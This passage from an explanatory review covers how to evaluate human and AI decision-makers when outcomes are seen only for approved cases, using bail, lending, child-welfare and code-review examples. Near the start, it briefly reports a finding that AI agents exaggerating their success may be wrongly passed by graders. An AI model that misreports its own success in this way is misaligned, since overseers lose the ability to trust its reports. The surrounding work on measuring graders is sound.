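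Vossler and colleagues include this uncertainty in their estimates by trying different assumptions about the grader and reporting how much the ranking changes. An evaluator can instead ask pass-or-fail questions, provided the grader treats all systems alike. Sun and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it does, because an agent that exaggerates its success may be wrongly passed more often than a candid one.

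A statistic can also seem to measure a grader when it actually describes the checklist. Zhu calculated a common reliability coefficient, KR-20, from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the science checklists. KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. The result was 0.5223, which many people would read as mediocre grading. But the same calculation on the correct verdicts, which contain no grading errors, gave 0.5231.

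The coefficient was low because the answers didn't differ very consistently from one another. In simulations that fixed the grader's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality. A company could therefore make a grader look more reliable by testing it on a mix of excellent and terrible work. Zhu recommends reporting the grader's coefficient alongside the coefficient for the correct verdicts, as well as how often the grader wrongly accepts or rejects an answer.

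### Using later failures to compare graders

The hospital study had two advantages that most evaluations of AI graders lack. Random assignment gave the radiologists comparable patients, and returning patients revealed some of the mistakes without anyone re-reading the X-rays. Chan and colleagues therefore didn't have to assume that radiologists make independent errors. If every radiologist shared a weakness, the records would show a high rate of misses for all of them.

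Some companies could copy this design. The software company that assigns code changes at random to two AI reviewers could count the faults users report within a month in the changes each one approved. A customer service department could count the complaints that a grader marked as resolved but customers raised again.

Of the two graders that each flag 22 of 100 pieces, the first would release two bad pieces and the second ten. Since they flag equally often, the second must also wrongly flag eight more good pieces. The company would learn this without labeling any work. If only half the faults came to light, it would see a difference of four instead of eight, but still in the right direction.

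As with a leniency instrument, the company must assign the work at random. Each grader's missed faults must also come to light at about the same rate. If one grader tends to miss crashes, which users report immediately, and the other misses security holes that nobody notices for a year, the second grader will look better than it is.

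## Scoring a decision rule when outcomes are seen only for approved cases

Users can report faults only in code that a reviewer approved. Counting those faults is enough to compare two reviewers if changes were assigned to them at random. But a court or company often wants to score a rule that has never decided a case, such as an algorithm that might replace its judges. The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judges detained, and the court has no release outcomes for those defendants. This is called the selective-labels problem. D'Amour encountered it in small loans, but researchers have studied it most closely in bail decisions.

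### Why the case file cannot fill the gap

The obvious remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated the effects of a sentencing tool in Virginia, and count the study among those that accept the missing outcomes as a limitation.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, 60 of them have a relative who offers them a place to live, which the file doesn't mention. The judges release those 60 and detain the other 40. Six of the 60 commit a new crime, and 16 of the 40 would have done so if released. An evaluator who assumes the 40 have the same 10% risk as the 60 will predict ten crimes if an algorithm releases everyone, when there would be 22. The algorithm can't distinguish the two groups either, because its only input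 is the file.

If the judges had instead reacted to something uninformative, such as a defendant's scowl, the evaluator's guess would have been right. She can't tell from the court's records which it was. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that earlier computer science methods had assumed that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome.

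*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is more cautious, giving only bounds on how well an algorithm would do when a judge may know things the data don't record. To get a single number, it needs two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, release is unrelated to how they would behave if released. The second, overlap, is that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Overlap often fails too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail. Data on released defendants may therefore contain nobody like them.

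### Contraction, step by step

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between judges to avoid guessing outcomes. They tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Its most lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 180 of them. Stricter judges release 800 of another 1,000, and police rearrest 150. The evaluator wants to know whether an algorithm could release as many people as the stricter judges with fewer rearrests.

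She starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judges released, because she knows what happened to all of them. The algorithm ranks these 900 by risk using only the recorded facts. She then removes the 100 riskiest, as if the algorithm had detained them. Police had rearrested 50 of those 100, so 800 people and 130 rearrests remain.

| | Released | Rearrests |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 180 |
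| Lenient judges, minus 100 people picked at random | 800 | 160 |
| Stricter judges | 800 | 150 |
| Lenient judges, minus the algorithm's 100 riskiest | 800 | 130 |

The stricter judges detained 100 more people than the lenient ones, which avoided 30 rearrests. Detaining 100 people at random would have avoided 20, and detaining the 100 chosen by the algorithm would have avoided 50. The lenient judges may well have relied on information that isn't in the files when they chose whom to release, but the comparison is still valid because the evaluator uses only real outcomes.

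Like leniency instruments, contraction needs random assignment and judges who affect rearrests only by releasing or detaining people. The algorithm's training data must exclude these 900 people, or it would be ranking defendants whose outcomes were already in that data. The evaluator also needs many cases. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the 20-rearrest gap has a margin of error of about 30. With 10,000 in each group, the gap would be 200 and the margin just under 100.

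This list omits monotonicity because the stricter judges don't have to agree with the lenient ones about anybody. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) nevertheless calls contraction a heuristic. It instead uses the assignment of decision-makers as an instrument, so that it can state formally what researchers can establish from the data.

### People whom even the lenient judges detained

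The figure of 130 rearrests applies to a court where lenient judges decide first and the algorithm then detains some of the people they would have released. A court that replaced its judges with the algorithm would get a different result, because the algorithm would rank all 1,000 defendants, including the 100 whom the lenient judges detained.

Suppose the algorithm, deciding alone, would release 40 of those 100. To keep its total at 800, it would have to detain 40 of the people whom the lenient judges released. If police rearrested 15 of those 40, that leaves 760 people with known outcomes, including 115 who were rearrested. The 40 newly released people could add between zero and 40 rearrests, so the total is somewhere between 115 and 155. The algorithm's total is lower than the stricter judges' 150 unless at least 35 of the 40 newly released people would be rearrested.

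That seems unlikely, but the lenient judges released nine defendants in ten and must have had some reason to detain the rest. An algorithm that overlooks that reason might release the very people who should be detained. Contraction can show what would happen if an algorithm detained some of the defendants whom lenient judges released, but not what would happen if it released anyone they had detained.

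### Bail in New York City

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They used records of pretrial decisions in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using a series of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. They used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what some of the detained defendants would have done if released. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, they repeated their analysis under several assumptions about what the judges might have known.

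According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the findings, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges would release. In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

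The second figure depends more on the assumptions. New York's judges released about 73% of defendants in this period, so jailing 41.9% fewer would mean releasing about 84%. Researchers could use contraction to check this only against judges who were already that lenient, and only for defendants those judges had released. For anyone else, the result depends on the researchers' assumptions.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. A mother may be likely to miss her court date, but a judge might release her because jail would leave her children without care. The simulation would count this as a mistake. It would also count mistakes against a judge who worries more about violence than about missed court dates.

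Kleinberg and colleagues had several replies. In New York City, the risk of failing to appear is the only legal basis for the decision in cases below the felony level, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study. The gains also persisted when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges wanted to spare people with jobs or families. The simulated reductions also covered violent crimes, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

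These replies work well for aims the researchers could name and measure. They are weaker for mercy that depends on what a judge sees in the courtroom, because she may consider what she sees even if the law forbids it.

They also found that a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime by more than the judges did, even though it used only the recorded facts. Such a model reproduces the judges' usual practice without their departures from it. If those departures had come from better information about risk, removing them should have made the results worse. The departures could still have been acts of mercy, which raise crime even though the judge has not misjudged the risk.

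### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimate the misconduct rate among all defendants, which contraction leaves out. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases practically everyone. If the court assigned her cases at random, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. Such a judge may not exist, but researchers can estimate her rate by extrapolating from how misconduct rates vary with leniency among real judges.

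In the contraction example, police rearrested 18.75% of the people the stricter judges released (150 of 800) and 20% of those the lenient judges released. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 21.25% when a judge releases everybody, or about 213 rearrests per 1,000 defendants. The 100 people the lenient judges detained would account for about 33 of those rearrests.

To score the algorithm, Arnold and colleagues extrapolate another rate, the share of released defendants whom the algorithm would also release and who then commit misconduct. For the lenient judges, this rate is 12.8% (115 of 900). If it is 13.3% (106 of 800) for the stricter judges, the line reaches 12.3% at full release, so of every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm would release about 123 who are later rearrested. This single estimate replaces the range of 115 to 155, and it favors the algorithm over the stricter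 judges.

The method doesn't require monotonicity, but it depends on how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. If those judges detained only the most dangerous people, 80 of the 100 they detained might reoffend if released. The rate for all defendants would then be 26% instead of 21.25%, but the judges' records would look the same. The estimate is more trustworthy when some judges release nearly everyone, because it then requires less extrapolation.

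Arnold and colleagues applied the method separately to Black and white defendants, using 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. They define discrimination as recommending release at different rates for Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Their algorithm did not use race, but when set to recommend release for 73% of defendants, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The unadjusted gap was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct potential explained about a quarter of it.

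The disparity came mostly from defendants who would miss court or be rearrested if released. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. An evaluator who counted only the detained defendants who would have neither missed court nor been rearrested could overlook most of the disparity. Rearrest also depends on policing. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the Black and white defendants in this group are not quite as comparable as the definition requires.

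In this case, the missing outcomes made little difference to the measured disparity, which would have been only 1.2 points lower using released defendants alone. The missing outcomes seem to matter more for accuracy. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold and colleagues built a simpler algorithm that corrects for them. A conventional algorithm learns only from people whom judges thought safe enough to release. The new algorithm also adjusts inputs such as past convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white ones with the same potential for misconduct. This adjustment removed a 2.5-point racial gap in predicted risk. Mean squared error fell by 12.1%, which means the typical error shrank by about 6%. Arnold and colleagues attribute this improvement to the correction for missing outcomes.

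### Testing a judge without knowing her aims

In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all the judges together. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) argues that this requires strong assumptions: the judges all have the same aims and equally good private information, and their aims don't vary with the kind of defendant. Rambachan instead tests each judge separately, allowing that she may know things the data omit and may weigh the two kinds of error however she likes.

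Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact may affect a judge's aims, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, no pattern of decisions can show that she misjudges risk. An evaluator therefore has to state which facts should matter only as signs of risk, and use other judges' decisions to limit the values the missing outcomes could take.

A hypothetical judge sees two groups of defendants of the same race. People in the first group face minor charges but have often missed court. She releases 50% of them, and 40% of those released fail to appear. People in the second group face serious charges but have never missed court. She releases 80% of them, and 7.5% of those released fail to appear.

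Her more lenient colleagues release 95 of every 100 people in the second group, and seven of them fail to appear. Even if all five of the people they detain would have failed to appear, the total would be at most 12 in 100. The judge releases six of those 12, so at most six of the 20 people she detains, or 30%, would fail to appear. Yet she releases other people with a 40% failure rate. If she cares about the charge only as a sign of risk, neither her private information nor her attitude to errors can explain this. She could detain fewer people from the second group and more from the first, and have fewer missed court dates with the same number in jail.

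Rambachan found contradictions of this kind among at least 20% of New York's judges between 2008 and 2013. These judges reacted too little to the difference between defendants who were predictably safe and those who were predictably risky. The true share may be higher, because the test detects mistakes only when no permitted explanation fits a judge's decisions. The test could also wrongly count a judge as mistaken. A judge who detains people on serious charges because she thinks they deserve it may be breaking bail law, but she isn't misjudging their risk.

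The results support a more limited role for algorithms than the headline figures of Kleinberg and colleagues might suggest. Rambachan's 2022 draft scores policies by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, assuming the worst about unobserved outcomes. When the algorithm decided only the very high-risk and very low-risk cases on which judges made mistakes, the score was never worse than when judges decided every case, and it was up to 20% better. When the algorithm replaced those judges in every case, the score could fall by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to detention.

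### Treating expert agreement as the answer

Contraction and Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation both rely on disagreement between judges, so neither has direct evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' agreement instead. If experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the evaluator records the refusal as correct and adds it to the data as if it were an observed outcome.

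De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the idea on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. The researchers used the first report about each of 47,305 children and trained one model to predict the workers' decisions. If the model gave a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, they labeled the case as one that would not have led to a placement.

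On the real data this changed little, because workers rarely dismissed reports with that much confidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues then replaced the labels with partly artificial ones, under which workers were right about every report they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on investigated cases now performed badly on the dismissed ones, and an evaluator who checked it only on investigated cases would not have noticed. The experiment shows that this blind spot can be serious, but the new labels rest on the same assumption as the method, that experts are right when they agree.

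Experts can agree because they share a prejudice. If every loan officer refuses applicants from a poor district, the method labels those applicants as defaulters. A model that refuses them then scores well, and a better model that approves the reliable ones scores worse. The bank will never discover the mistake, because it doesn't lend to anyone in the district. The New York judges shared a similar habit of treating low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge was serious.

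De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge the danger that experts share misconceptions. The follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated experts with shared biases. Its method of combining expert decisions with observed outcomes did best in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. An evaluator can't tell from real data whether they are in that situation. Expert agreement is safest as a label where the experts have some other source of feedback, as doctors do when they later learn how similar patients fared.

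### When an AI made the earlier decisions

The same gap appears wherever AI systems screen loan applications, research proposals or code changes. A rejected proposal never produces a result, and a rejected code change never causes or prevents an outage.

Contraction is easy to apply to AI evaluation. The lenient code reviewer from the earlier example approved 800 of every 1,000 changes, which led to 50 incidents, and the strict one approved 600, which led to 40. To test a new model, the company can have it pick the 200 riskiest of the 800 changes the lenient reviewer approved. If the remaining 600 caused only 25 incidents, the new model is better than the strict reviewer at the same level of strictness. This test takes almost no extra work because the company already has the incident records.

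Using the file to estimate missing outcomes is also easier to defend for an AI reviewer than for a judge. If the reviewer saw only the code and a short description, and the company kept both, the record contains everything the reviewer reacted to. But the method also requires overlap, meaning approved changes that resemble the rejected ones, and this is likely to be missing because a reviewer with a fixed cutoff rejects the same kind of change every time. Human judges know things that the file omits, but they are inconsistent, so similar defendants often get different decisions, which provides overlap.

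An AI reviewer can also be inconsistent, which is useful here. Suppose the company reruns the old reviewer many times on a change it once approved, and the reviewer approves the change in only 20% of runs. For every such change the reviewer approved, it rejected about four similar ones. The company can therefore count the approved change's outcome five times when estimating the effects of a more lenient reviewer. This works only if the company still has the same model version and the reviewer's variation is random. It provides no information about changes that the reviewer rejects on every run.

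### Approving a random share of rejected cases

A lender can get some of the missing outcomes by approving some of the loans its AI refuses. Suppose the AI refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applications, and the lender picks 200 of the refusals by lottery and makes the loans anyway. If 60 of the 200 borrowers default, the lender can estimate that about 30% of all the refused applicants would have defaulted, with a margin of error of about six points. The lender doesn't have to assume anything about what the AI saw or how the trend continues.

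If each default costs the lender $600 and each repaid loan earns $100, the experiment loses $36,000 on the defaults and earns $14,000 on the rest, for a net cost of $22,000. A loan is worth making if the risk of default is below about 14%, so the AI was right to refuse these applicants as a group. But suppose 80 of the 200 had scored just below its cutoff, and only eight of them defaulted. Loans to people like them would be profitable, which suggests that the cutoff is too strict. With only 80 loans, though, the true default rate could be from about 3% to 17%.

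The lender could learn more for the same money by sampling unevenly. It might approve one in ten of the applicants it would otherwise refuse near the cutoff, where the results could change its policy, and one in a hundred of the rest. To estimate totals, it would count each loan from the first group ten times and each from the second a hundred times.

Random approvals can also be used to score a new model that would approve different people, but the usable sample is much smaller. If the new model would approve 500 of the 4,000 refused applicants, only about 25 of them will be among the 200 approved at random. Three defaults among those 25 would imply about 60 among the 500, with a margin of error as large as the estimate.

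*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) studies how to balance the losses from learning against its later benefits. In its simplest case, which ignores differences between applicants, the best policy is to start with a lenient approval threshold and tighten it as outcomes accumulate. Early approvals are worth more because the lender can use what it learns for longer. A lender whose applicants change from year to year should keep approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, since old outcomes will gradually stop being representative of new applicants.

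The lottery has to select refusals at random. If staff choose which refusals to reconsider, they will pick the promising ones, and the selective-labels problem returns. Staff should also not know which loans came from the lottery, because they might monitor those borrowers more closely and prevent some defaults.

The bigger restriction is that a bad approval can harm people other than the institution that grants it. A court can't release a random sample of the people its judges consider dangerous, because they might hurt strangers who never agreed to the risk. At the child-maltreatment hotline, approving a call means investigating it, so random approval would send officials to families that had given no cause for suspicion. Even a loan can harm the borrower, since a default may leave her in debt and unable to borrow again. A lender could reduce that harm by keeping the random loans small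 and not pursuing borrowers who default.

With code, the company can often run rejected changes in a test environment, or release them to a few of its own employees and withdraw them as soon as a problem appears. It should exclude changes that the reviewer rejected for exposing customers' data, and a research funder should exclude proposals rejected as dangerous. The experiment can't evaluate these excluded rejections, so the evaluator should report how many there are.

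Courts that assign defendants to judges at random already run a milder form of this experiment. Each judge releases only the defendants she thinks should be released, and researchers can still observe outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have detained. An organization that considers random approval unethical could randomly assign cases among reviewers it trusts and apply contraction or extrapolation to the results.

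### When approval reveals no agreed outcome

All these methods assume that the outcome of an approved case eventually shows whether approval was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk assessment for their review partly because failing to appear and reoffending are comparatively clear outcomes. They note that the legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award are much harder to measure.

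A funder could pay for 20 randomly chosen proposals that its AI had rejected, and in two years it might have 20 papers. The papers could resolve experts' disagreements about whether the methods would work, but experts who disagreed about which questions are worth asking would probably disagree about the papers too. The funder could count citations instead, but that would make popularity its aim, and a reviewer who valued something else would look mistaken.

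No correction for missing outcomes can help here, because the approved cases have no agreed outcome either.

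## Comparing human, AI-assisted and AI-only decisions in a trial

Few courts would let an AI system decide bail, but many already show judges an algorithm's advice. An evaluator can test whether the advice helps by withholding it in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael and Imai worked out what such a trial can measure and applied their method to a bail court in Wisconsin.

A program produces a recommendation for every case, and a coin toss determines whether the judge sees it. The judge makes the decision either way, so the court doesn't have to trust the program to decide who is released. The defendant never learns whether the judge saw a recommendation. Later, the evaluator checks how the released defendants behaved.

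The coin toss gives both halves a similar mix of defendants, including in ways that nobody recorded, so the comparison is still fair if the judge reacts to things that aren't in the file. Unlike contraction, the trial doesn't need both lenient and strict judges, so it can work in a court with only one judge.

### Measuring the difference between two unknown error rates

Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 cases, with these results:

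| | With AI advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 150 | 170 |
| Released and not rearrested | 600 | 590 |
| Detained | 250 | 240 |

The evaluator can count the false negatives, and there are 20 fewer with the advice. She can't count the false positives, but she can work out how much they differ between the two halves. Leaving chance aside, both halves contain the same number of harmless people. Judges who saw the advice released ten more of them, so they detained ten fewer. This holds whatever the total is. If it is 700, the judges detained 100 harmless people with the advice and 110 without it, and if it is 800, they detained 200 and 210. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the advice removed 30 errors per 1,000 cases.

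The exact error rates remain unknown, because the counts show only that between 600 and 830 of every 1,000 defendants were harmless. Judges with the advice therefore made between 150 and 380 errors per 1,000 defendants, and judges without it made between 180 and 410. Although these ranges largely overlap, judges with the advice made 30 fewer errors whatever the true number of harmless defendants.

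An evaluator who compared only rearrests could reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the advice had simply made judges stricter, so that they released 150 people who were rearrested and 560 who were not. Rearrests would still fall by 20, but judges would detain 30 more harmless people, a net increase of ten errors. The advice would be worth having only if one harmful release were worse than one and a half needless detentions.

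To allow for unequal costs, let c be the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. The change in total cost is then

change in false negatives + c × change in false positives.

D'Amour shows that an evaluator can get the same answer from two figures that many organizations already track, the number of approvals and the number of approvals that go wrong:

(1 + c) × change in harmful releases − c × change in releases.

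Here that is 2 × (−20) − (−10), or −30. Ben-Michael and Imai's journal article and D'Amour's commentary both print an intermediate step of the derivation with the sign reversed, which would give a reduction of 10 errors instead of 30. The article's theorem is correct.

The trial has to be large. With 1,000 cases in each half, the difference of 30 errors has a margin of error of about 66. Detecting that improvement of 3 percentage points reliably would take about 10,000 cases in each half.

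Keeping defendants unaware of the advice matters because the method assumes that the advice affects their behavior only through the judge's decision. Suppose judges made the same decisions in both halves of the trial, but told some defendants in the half with advice that a computer had rated them dangerous, and this warning prevented 20 released people from being rearrested. The trial would record 20 fewer rearrests and 20 more harmless releases, and the evaluator would credit the advice with removing 40 errors even though it had changed no decisions.

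### Why AI acting alone can only be bounded

The AI never decides a case in this trial, but its recommendation is on record for every defendant. Suppose it would release 700 of every 1,000. The judges treated those 700 as follows:

| Of the 700 people the AI would release | With AI advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 80 | 90 |
| Released and not rearrested | 530 | 490 |
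| Detained | 90 | 120 |

The judges who decided without advice released 180 people whom the AI would have detained, and police rearrested 80 of them. Detaining all 180 would have prevented 80 false negatives but created 100 false positives, a net increase of 20 errors.

The difficulty is the 120 people whom the judges detained and the AI would release. If they were all harmless, releasing them would remove 120 errors. If they would all have done harm, it would add 120. So the AI alone might make 100 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the judges, or 140 more. That range is 240 errors, or 24 percentage points. D'Amour gives its width for a trial with one group of judges:

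width = (1 + c) × share of cases that the human refused and the AI would approve.

With equal costs and a 12% share, this is 2 × 12%, or 24 points.

The other half of the trial narrows the range. Judges with the advice released 530 harmless people from this group, so the matching 700 people in the other half must also include at least 530 harmless people. The judges there released only 490 harmless people, so at least 40 of the 120 people they detained were harmless and at most 80 would have done harm. The AI alone would make between 100 fewer errors and 60 more, a range of 16 points.

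A quicker way to get the same width is to take the larger count from each of the first two rows. These add up to 90 + 530 = 620 of the 700 people, leaving 80 unknown. Ben-Michael and Imai prove that no method can give a narrower range without more information or assumptions. D'Amour notes that their range is narrower than the one from contraction, which uses outcomes only from the most lenient decision-maker.

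The evaluator can score any system this way, even one built after the trial, as long as she can run it on the old files. The range is narrow for a system that decides much as the judges did, but it widens the more often the system would release people whom the judges detained, and may become too wide to be useful.

### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. The county's risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, predicts missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes from the person's age and criminal history. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation. Ben-Michael and Imai analyzed 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below come from the counts in their 2024 draft.

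| | With the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 948 | 943 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Judge demanded cash bail when the recommendation was release | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Judge demanded cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 51.6% | 43.3% |

Seeing the score made judges more likely to follow its recommendations, both harsher and more lenient, and the two effects nearly canceled out. But Ben-Michael and Imai found no significant change in either kind of error for any of the three outcomes they used.

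A trial of this size has a margin of error of roughly six or seven percentage points, so it could easily miss a benefit as modest as the three-point improvement in the invented example. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and Imai present the results as an illustration of their method.

They also estimated what would happen if the score's recommendation became the decision. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judges. Following it would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail, with no significant difference in false negatives.

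The article's abstract says that replacing the judge with the score makes classification worse. For new crimes, that is too strong if unnecessary bail and a release followed by a new crime are equally bad. The data favor the judges only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, and many people would say it is less bad. For violent crimes, the draft reports a threshold of 0.35, so the data favor the judges even if a violent crime is almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. Only 5% of cases led to a violent crime, so nearly all of the extra bail was unnecessary by that standard. The data did not favor the score under any weighting of the two errors.

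These errors also mean something slightly different from those in the earlier bail examples. Some people pay cash bail and go free, so a false positive here is an unnecessary demand for money, which may or may not lead to jail. If someone would commit a crime whether or not the judge demanded bail, the method counts the demand as correct even though it didn't prevent the crime.

Ben-Michael and Imai also looked for when judges should see the score. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show the score only when several risk factors were high, which removed about one error per 100 cases. They chose the rule and measured its benefit on the same data, so even that benefit may be overestimated.

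### Llama 3 as a bail judge

Ben-Michael and Imai used the same data to test Meta's Llama 3, a language model that had played no part in the trial. They gave it the 12 facts about each defendant that the score uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail far more often than the judges did, again with no significant difference in false negatives.

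This is weak evidence about what AI can do now. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the prompt required the decision before the explanation, so the model couldn't work through the case before answering. It was instructed to demand bail if the risks were "too high", but wasn't given a way to weigh unnecessary bail against a new crime, or the rate at which released defendants in the county reoffend. A model could easily be too strict under those instructions even if it were good at telling safer defendants from riskier ones.

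Ben-Michael and Imai have published their data and code, so an evaluator can run a 2026 model on the same cases without a new trial. She should ask it for the probability of a new crime and set the cutoff herself, so that she can measure how well it predicts separately from how strict it is. Even a much better model could learn only a limited amount from 12 facts, so a fairer comparison would give it the documents that the judge read. GPT-5's success at applying legal rules doesn't show that a model would do well here, because predicting what a defendant will do is a different task.

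### Judges who override an algorithm

The conclusion of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) seems to contradict the Dane County results. The study covered 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, all of whom saw an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

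Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people would therefore do as well as the algorithm. A judge does worse only if she ranks defendants less accurately.

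They filled in the missing outcomes with the same kind of extrapolation that Arnold and colleagues used, but repeated it for the defendants below each risk score. The trend doesn't have to extend far, because judges already released 88% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 20 extra cases per 1,000 defendants.

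These figures depend on the extrapolation. Angelova and colleagues report that if the missing outcomes could take any value, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got similar results when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and Ben-Michael and Imai did not. In the invented example below, the release rates are close to those in Dane County, and 200 of the 1,000 defendants would do harm if released.

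| | Judges | Algorithm at its own cutoff | Algorithm at the judges' release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 640 | 750 |
| Released and did harm | 120 | 80 | 105 |
| Detained but harmless | 170 | 240 | 155 |
| Total errors | 290 | 320 | 260 |

The algorithm is better than the judges at ranking defendants, but its designers chose a strict cutoff, so it makes more errors overall than they do. Ben-Michael and Imai's comparison corresponds to the first two columns of numbers, and Angelova and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the judges' column and the last one. A court about to adopt an algorithm needs the first comparison if the cutoff is fixed, and both if it can move the cutoff.

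The studies also differ in what they can show about advice. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge worked with the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues can't show whether seeing its advice improved judges' decisions. The advice could have helped considerably and still left most judges worse than the algorithm alone.

Local conditions probably matter too. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. The better judges there said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The same trial could therefore make human discretion look valuable in a court with unusually good judges and show the reverse elsewhere.

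Angelova and colleagues caution that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm.

### When a recommendation adds no new information

Advice can also change decisions without telling the judge anything new. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. Judges could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but did not change how risk was calculated.

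Among these defendants, release without money bail rose from a rate of 31% by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Part of the rise may have come from the risk ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them, but Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she finds that the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30–40% more common among defendants near the cutoff for high risk, an increase of about five or six percentage points from their usual rate of 16%.

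Her explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can say she followed the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Judges had to give a reason, even if only a few words, when they departed from the recommendation, and some may have followed it because the legislature had told them what it wanted. The data also cover less than three months before the law.

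The risk threshold that designers choose for recommending leniency can matter as much as how well the algorithm predicts. Kentucky recommended leniency in 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. With a stricter threshold, the same predictions would have pushed many decisions away from leniency. The Dane County judges saw both risk scores and a recommendation, so the trial can't separate their effects. An evaluator could do that by splitting cases into three groups, where judges see a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, or neither.

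Albright's study measures how much judges' decisions changed, but not whether they improved. Likewise, evaluators of AI advice should not treat high compliance as evidence that the advice is good.

### What the trial needs on a contested task

The method works for yes-or-no decisions but doesn't fit sentencing, where a judge chooses a number of years. An evaluator could record only whether the judge imposed prison, but would then miss cases where the judge gave five years instead of two because of the AI's advice.

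She also needs an outcome that people accept as showing whether approval was right. The choice of outcome can greatly affect the result. In Dane County, the cost ratio at which the judges did better was 1.78 for new crimes and 0.35 for violent ones. When people disagree about which outcome matters, she should choose several before the trial and report the results for all of them.

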